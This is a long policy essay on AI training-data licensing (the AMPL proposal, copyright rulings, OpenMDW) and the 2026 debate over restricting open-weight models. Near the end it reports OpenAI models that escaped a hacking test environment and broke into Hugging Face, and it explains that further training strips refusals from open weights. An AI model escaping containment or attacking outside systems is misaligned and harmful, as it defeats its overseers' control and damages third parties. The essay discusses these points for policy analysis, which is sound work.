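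A library adds the essay to a public data set. It doesn't have to pay the watchmaker, but it has to keep her terms attached to the essay and pass them on. It also needs her permission to republish the text, which is separate from permission to train. Wang's standard of openness therefore requires more of authors than his licence does, since outsiders can inspect the data only if authors let someone publish it. A university then trains a model on the data set. It has to give teachers and researchers free access and tell everyone who downloads the model about the terms.

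Finally, a company downloads the model, adapts it and earns $100 million a year selling it as a tutor. It owes the watchmaker something. Suppose it pays 1% of its revenue, or $1 million, to all the authors in proportion to their text. Her essay is about 2,700 tokens out of a trillion, so she gets $1,000,000 × 2,700 / 1,000,000,000,000, or about a quarter of a cent, which is less than it would cost to send. Payment could make sense for a large archive or a shared fund, but an individual gains mainly from the other terms, such as free access for schools.

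Under those other terms, the company would lose many of its likely customers if the tutor had to be free for teachers too. But if the duty applied only to the university's model, anyone could escape it by making a small change and selling the result. The licence would have to specify how much change ends the duty, and Wang didn't give a threshold in either interview.

### Can the terms bind a stranger?

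Wang points out that people mostly get software by accepting a licence, which is a contract. The watchmaker's reader may never have accepted any terms. Rutt gave the example of The WELL, an online community whose members may not quote one another without permission. The rule works because members agree to it when they join and can be expelled for breaking it. Wang wants to try AMPL on Bluesky, where users could set their terms in a profile. But Bluesky posts are public. When someone published a million of them as a data set in 2024, angry users got it taken down without needing a contract.

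Contracts do more for people who can refuse access to their material. Authors Alliance complains that American publishers take away fair-use rights researchers would otherwise have by adding restrictions to the licences that libraries sign for electronic journals. A journal publisher can refuse access to a library that won't sign, but the watchmaker can refuse access to her essay only by hiding it from the public.

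In the European Union, copyright owners can legally keep their work out of commercial text and data mining with a machine-readable notice, though research organisations may mine it anyway. An AMPL notice could serve as this refusal, which the author would lift for developers who accept her terms. Creative Commons (2025) has been developing its own preference signals and working on a technical standard for them with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's rules. A shared format would at least take away developers' excuse that their crawlers couldn't read the notice.

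American law gives less help. Open-source licences can be enforced because anyone who copies software without accepting the conditions normally infringes copyright. But if training is fair use, the developer needs no permission and can ignore the conditions. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025, in the Anthropic case and one against Meta, that training language models on books was fair use. The judge in the Meta case stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments, and that training would often be unlawful where the resulting models flooded the market with competing works. A judge in Delaware had already ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival research tool. These were trial-court decisions on particular facts, but both California judges refused to count lost fees for AI training as a harm to the authors, so AMPL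 couldn't create a right to payment just by offering a price.

European decisions vary too. LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image data sets, won a copyright case in Germany under an exception for scientific research, as Guadamuz (2026) reported on the blog TechnoLlama. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice, in *Like Company v Google*, whether training a chatbot on press articles counts as reproducing them. Wang expected such differences, and told Rutt that developers would train wherever it was legal and carry the model out on a flash drive. In a London case, Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain.

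Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, doubts that stricter licences work, since the big AI companies already train on works with all rights reserved. She is probably right about companies determined to take everything. But Wang is thinking of customers who would pay for assurance that a model won't get them sued. He compares this to fair trade. A fair-trade label doesn't bind people who buy ordinary coffee, but it can support growers if enough shoppers look for it. Rutt thought that only a statute would settle the matter, and feared that the copyright lobby would write it.

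### Mixing data, and the firms that trained first

Inherited terms are hard to combine. If the watchmaker insists that any model trained on her essay carry AMPL, and another author insists on a different licence, no developer can obey both with one model. Even when terms don't directly conflict, the strictest one applies to the whole model. A single non-commercial essay among a million would make the model non-commercial, so a sensible developer would leave it out, and authors who demand the most may therefore have no influence over the model.

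Ramya Chandrasekhar, a legal researcher at the French research agency CNRS, adds in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* that nobody knows whether inherited duties legally pass from training data to a model's output. She still sees some value in a variety of licences, because communities want different things. One from the University of Pretoria, for example, places more requirements on users in rich countries than on those in developing ones. But she also notes that the Allen Institute, one of Wang's two models of openness, first released its training data set Dolma under a licence that required reports on new uses, then switched to more permissive terms after the community objected.

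Wang's commercial terms could also keep the Open Source Initiative from accepting the models as open source, even if their data were fully open to inspection. The initiative's software definition bars licences from discriminating against fields of endeavour, and the initiative counts business as one. A model that inherited a duty to pay above some level of revenue would probably fail that test.

Rutt raised the most awkward objection, that companies that trained before AMPL existed have already used the old material, so new conditions might fall mainly on newcomers. Wang replied that those companies were gambling, and that courts in each country would decide. The gamble has gone fairly well for the largest ones. Anthropic could afford $1.5 billion, which would have put almost any start-up out of business.

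Wang could have drawn a better answer to Rutt's worry about newcomers from his own examples. Authors could let open research models train on their work for free and charge commercial labs, which would favour newcomers. Old data also goes out of date, and Chandrasekhar reports a warning that developers may exhaust the indexed web by 2028, which would make new writing more valuable. Such terms work only if the large labs obey them, and the labs don't have to where training is fair use.

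### Two projects called AMPL

At the end of 2024, Wang told Rutt that he had worked on the idea for about a year and a half and would hold workshops early in 2025 to write a first draft. Harvard Law School's *New Legal Directions for a Global AI Commons* (2025) announced that he and Chandler Vaughn, whom it calls his co-founder at an unnamed company, would propose "a new route forward" at Harvard that April. In *Building the Innovation Commons for AI*, an announcement for an Austin meetup, Wang promised an update on the project and the feedback he had received from sceptics. The two announcements show that he kept working on the idea, but neither gives terms that a lawyer could examine.

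AI Commons does have a draft, at version 0.9, and also calls it AMPL. AI Commons' *AMPL* expands the name as AI Model Public License, while its *Licensing & Policy* expands it as AI Model and Data Permission Layer. The draft's design closely resembles Wang's, with a permissive base and optional modules for inherited terms, attribution, ethical limits and payment above a revenue threshold. The payments would go into a shared pool, which would avoid sending tiny sums to individuals, such as the watchmaker's quarter of a cent.

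AI Commons traces the licence to its own work since 2018 and doesn't credit Wang. Its *People* lists neither Wang nor Vaughn. The group met in December 2025 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Wang had spoken in April, but a shared venue and acronym don't establish a connection. AI Commons presents its draft legal text as a demonstration of a common vocabulary for permissions and says it isn't asking the field to adopt the text as a licence.

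### The licence that companies have adopted

Developers have adopted a much simpler licence, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW, which covers a model's weights, code, documentation and any accompanying data. Users may do what they like with these if they keep the licence and the copyright notices, and there are no conditions on the model's outputs. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on the foundation's behalf in August 2026. Nvidia had used that version for 19 models by then.

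OpenMDW doesn't require developers to release any training data or say where it came from, and it makes users solely responsible for clearing other people's rights in the material. Under AMPL, the company selling the tutor would receive the watchmaker's terms along with the model, whereas under OpenMDW it would receive only a warning that she might have rights that it would have to clear. OpenMDW is therefore easy to adopt, but it does almost nothing to solve the problem Wang is concerned with.

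The review centred on a clause that ends a user's licence if the user sues anyone for copyright or patent infringement over the model. Pamela Chestek, an open-source lawyer, imagined a developer copying a programmer's code into a model package in breach of the code's licence. If the programmer sued, she would lose the right to use the package. "Open source developers get exploited enough without being exploited by their own community", Chestek wrote. Dolan answered that the programmer could still win damages or an injunction, and would hardly want to keep using a model she called unlawful.

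That answer is fair for someone who can easily switch, but less convincing for a small firm that has built its product on the model and would have to replace it before going to court. Richard Fontana of Red Hat also worried that the licence defined the material too vaguely, so that a user might lose the licence to other models because of a claim about one. The initiative hadn't reached a decision when Open Source For You covered the review in August.

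## Should open models be protected or restricted?

No licence will stop a criminal from using a downloaded model to break into a hospital's computers. In July 2026 the US government was threatening the Chinese makers of the strongest open-weight models, and many American companies feared losing access to the models. Wang's interviews predate that dispute, but in them he explained how dangerous he thinks AI is and what people should do about it.

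### Fire, writing and the bomb

At the Paris summit, Wang heard politicians describe AI as the next Manhattan Project. He told High Signal that the comparison reminded him of Tom Lehrer's song about one country after another getting the bomb. In response, he cited the eighty lines of code on his phone and said that nobody needs a Hanford, the huge site in Washington State where the United States made plutonium.

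Wang was tired of both extremes, the people who want $500 billion for graphics chips and the people who want to shut down the data centres. If officials tell the public that some country is building the murderous computer from the *Terminator* films, he said, people will get scared and start boycotting things. He thinks a country would do better to teach its citizens what AI is and how to use it. Every schoolchild could then carry an AI tutor that costs little more than the electricity to run it.

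The eighty lines show that the method is no secret, but they reveal almost nothing about what a trained model can do, because its abilities are in the weights. The same short program could run a model that writes sonnets or one that finds security flaws in a bank's software. The nuclear bomb is also an awkward example for Wang, because physicists have understood its principles for decades and governments limit its spread largely by controlling uranium and plutonium. By Wang's own account, a model also needs something scarce, a supercomputer, so the comparison gives some support to people who want to control chips. A finished model is harder to contain than a bomb, since anyone who has the weights can easily copy them.

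Wang thinks AI can do harm. He told a group of lawyers and policy people in Washington that it might rank with fire and writing among humanity's discoveries, because he wanted to shock them out of their complacency. On The Jim Rutt Show, he compared AI to the control systems of early computing, which sense the world, act on it and check the result in a loop. Some fighter jets already keep flying while the pilot is unconscious. Wang warned that such systems are outpacing people and "could run away from us", and he admitted that this is close to what the people he calls doomers fear.

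These views are partly compatible. Fire is dangerous, yet nearly every household uses it, and people manage the danger with good habits, building codes and fire brigades. Public education supplies only the habits. It helps with people who would misuse AI through ignorance, but not with someone who understands it well and means harm. It also does little about systems that their operators can't control. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Their worry resembles Wang's, but they want a way to slow AI development, whereas he told Rutt that raising awareness was the only real thing anyone could do for now.

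### The robot and its cage

Wang's most practical idea about safety comes from factories. An industrial robot arm can't see, and it can kill a worker who is within reach when the power comes on. Factories still use these arms, but they put a red stop button six feet away, tape off the floor and sometimes build a cage.

Wang was talking about AI agents. If a model writes a database query for an analyst, he would have a separate program check that the query touches only the tables the analyst asked about. He would also like to see which files generated code will read and write before he runs it. Bowne-Anderson presumed that factories had learned their precautions from serious accidents. Wang said you'd hope that people had a bit more foresight than that, "but probably not".

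This is sensible advice about accidents, and it applies to both open and closed models. A company can even build a stronger cage around an open-weight model, because it can run the model on a machine with no internet connection. But the method only works if the owner wants the cage. Factory owners generally do, partly because they pay when an arm hurts someone. It is unclear, however, whether a company is liable if it releases a model that someone later uses in a large attack. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, found no precedent.

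An attacker who downloads a model won't take safety precautions. A closed lab can refuse a request, notice suspicious use and cut off the customer, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this once someone else is running it.

Wang was talking about copyright when he remarked that someone could carry a model abroad on a flash drive. Doing so would also get around safety rules, though he didn't make that argument. Kimi K3 is too big for most flash drives even at 4 bits per weight, but it fits on a cheap portable disk. Running it takes a rack of expensive chips, which puts it out of reach of a lone amateur for a while, but not of a well-funded gang or a government.

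### July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Newcomer's timeline. Fortune (2026) quoted Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, as saying it "may be the single biggest release of the year".

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Within a week of the release of Moonshot's K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction the labs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of building it by distillation. SiliconANGLE noted strong suspicions of industrial-scale distillation, but no evidence that K3 had learned anything from Mythos, Anthropic's most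 powerful model.

Nearly 200 start-ups that had built products on Chinese models signed a letter asking President Trump not to cut them off from those models, The New Stack's *25 firms defend open weights* reported. One founder predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". A White House official dismissed the reports of a coming ban as "baseless speculation", according to SmarterX.

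Twenty-five larger organisations published their own letter on 24 July. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined that weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a school or a small business use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, make suppliers compete, and keep customers from being locked in. They ask the US government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, pay for shared data sets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

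They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of a released model and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also argue that models will become safer as more people examine them, as happened with open-source software.

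That last argument is weaker than it looks. Users of pandas want its fixes, but an attacker will keep the old version of a model if the developer publishes a safer one. Outside scrutiny still helps developers build the next model and alerts honest users to problems in the current one, but it doesn't stop someone who has already downloaded the dangerous version from using it.

### What Anaconda added

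Anaconda backed the letter in a post on 28 July and announced in another on 30 July that it had signed. Neither post mentions Wang, so they are evidence of the company's position but not necessarily of his. Anaconda's *Open Weights* (2026) restated the letter's case in commercial terms, arguing that a business using a closed model hands a frontier lab the value of its data with every request. Wang had been more careful, telling Rutt that privacy was mostly a moot concern.

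Anaconda (2026) claimed that open weights let customers verify a model and therefore trust it from the first day. This overstates the case, because a bank can test how a downloaded model behaves and still not know what data it was trained on.

In the same post, Anaconda wrote, "Openness by itself does not make you secure," and called an open model that nobody can test or govern "a different kind of exposure". The industry letter would have been better with this caveat. Anaconda sells the remedy, but the caveat is right, and it is close to Wang's point about robots. Checked packages and access controls protect a hospital from its own mistakes with a model, but not from a stranger who has downloaded the same model to attack it, which is the case that worries Anthropic.

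### What Amodei proposed instead

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that didn't sign. Axios reported that this led people, including David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, to accuse the company of using safety to protect its business. In a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good.

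His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Openness has little to do with that fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. His secondary fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself will have serious alignment problems. He argued that open weights could make these risks worse, but that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

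He proposed three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with weaker models from start-ups and universities exempt.

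Amodei and the signatories agree on several points. Both oppose a blanket ban, both think open weights help competition and give customers more control, and both admit that nobody can recall a released model. They also describe distillation in similar terms. The signatories call it a normal technique that companies sometimes abuse, and they want targeted legal remedies for the abuse. Amodei wrote that he had the same measure in mind.

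A company may struggle to find a legal remedy when a rival distils its model. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, but terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them. Frontier labs therefore have some of the same trouble protecting their models' answers that an author would have protecting an essay with Wang's licence.

The main disagreement is about when to act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a hosted service, which its owner can change or switch off, but with downloadable weights it means waiting until a model has hurt someone, when it can no longer be withdrawn. Amodei's tests would come before release. He has the better argument here, though his company can afford the tests more easily than a small open-source team can. Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting weaker models is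 the right way to address that problem, but that AI labs shouldn't set the threshold alone.

The shutdown of Fable 5 shows what can go wrong when a government has the power to stop a model. It followed a dispute between Anthropic and the White House over how serious a security vulnerability was and lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* pointed out that Anthropic's protest in June made much the same argument as the letter's signatories did in July. A testing law would need published standards and a quick appeal, or it could lead to more such shutdowns.

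Even without a ban, Amodei's other two measures would affect open models. Chinese companies make most of the open models that customers use. If Amodei is right that chips and distillation keep those companies within a few months of the frontier, cutting off both would make the best open models worse. Customers of closed labs would have worse alternatives, which would weaken Wang's check on the labs' power. That may be worth accepting to keep an authoritarian state from taking the lead, but the statement doesn't treat it as a drawback.

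By the end of July the administration had accused and threatened Chinese labs but had not banned their models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observed that nobody would admit to leading the campaign against open weights. Some officials leaned toward restricting open weights because of China, but did not ask for a complete ban.

### How much do open weights help an attacker?

A developer who wants to release a model's weights can leave cyberattack material out of its training, but this offers limited protection because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find bugs in a customer's program can often find them in other people's programs too, and the developer can't remove that ability without making the model much less useful.

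The precaution may still be worth taking, because a long attack can fail at any step. Suppose it lowered a model's chance of completing each step from 90% to 80%. An attack that needed ten successes in a row would then work about 11% of the time instead of 35%. But someone running the model on their own machines can try again as often as they like, with nobody watching.

Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. A model taught to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge, and further training can remove the refusals. Teaching a model dangerous material that was left out of its original training takes more work, so leaving it out is probably the stronger safeguard, though this doesn't prevent the model from gaining dangerous abilities from harmless sources. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to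 make open weights safer, but he gave no results.

The worst incident of that July involved closed models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals turned down, when the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI took about ten days to notice. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack, using commercial models that were restricted in the skills its defenders needed. Mishcon de Reya concludes that vendors' safeguards hold back only people who follow the rules. It adds that authorized security testers often have to use open-weight models because commercial models refuse to help them.

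Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Redis creator who blogs as antirez, thinks the incident shows that the real danger is inside frontier labs. He considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious accident to happen while a lab's staff are testing a new model. He may well be right about the first accident, but OpenAI's models did this with their refusals turned down, and anyone can turn down the refusals of an open-weight model. The incident is a good argument against trusting closed labs to supervise themselves, and also a rather worrying sign of what equally capable open models could do.

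Whether to restrict an open model depends a lot on how close it is to the frontier. Mishcon de Reya draws this point from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, and finds the case for restriction much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at hacking. A lag of about four months between closed and open models also gives a software company time to find and fix its own weaknesses with the best closed model before attackers can download something as good. This delay is useful even though some hospitals will take longer than that to install the fix.

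Four months would be nearly useless against a new virus. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years even if it went as well as the Covid vaccines did. The signatories' claim that broad access favours defenders is plausible for software, where the same model can find a security flaw and help fix it, but they offer no reason to believe it about biology. A sensible rule would therefore be much stricter about biological abilities than about hacking, and would leave most open models unrestricted.

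The rule would also have to test open and closed models differently, because a uniform test would be too easy on open models. A closed model can pass partly because its owner filters requests and watches for abuse, but an open-weight model should have to pass with its refusals trained away, since some users will remove them.

No American test can stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. Without that cooperation, the United States could control only which models its own companies offer. Anaconda already checks software before banks and hospitals install it, and it could refuse to supply a model that had failed the test. That would protect its customers, but anyone else could still download the model from abroad.
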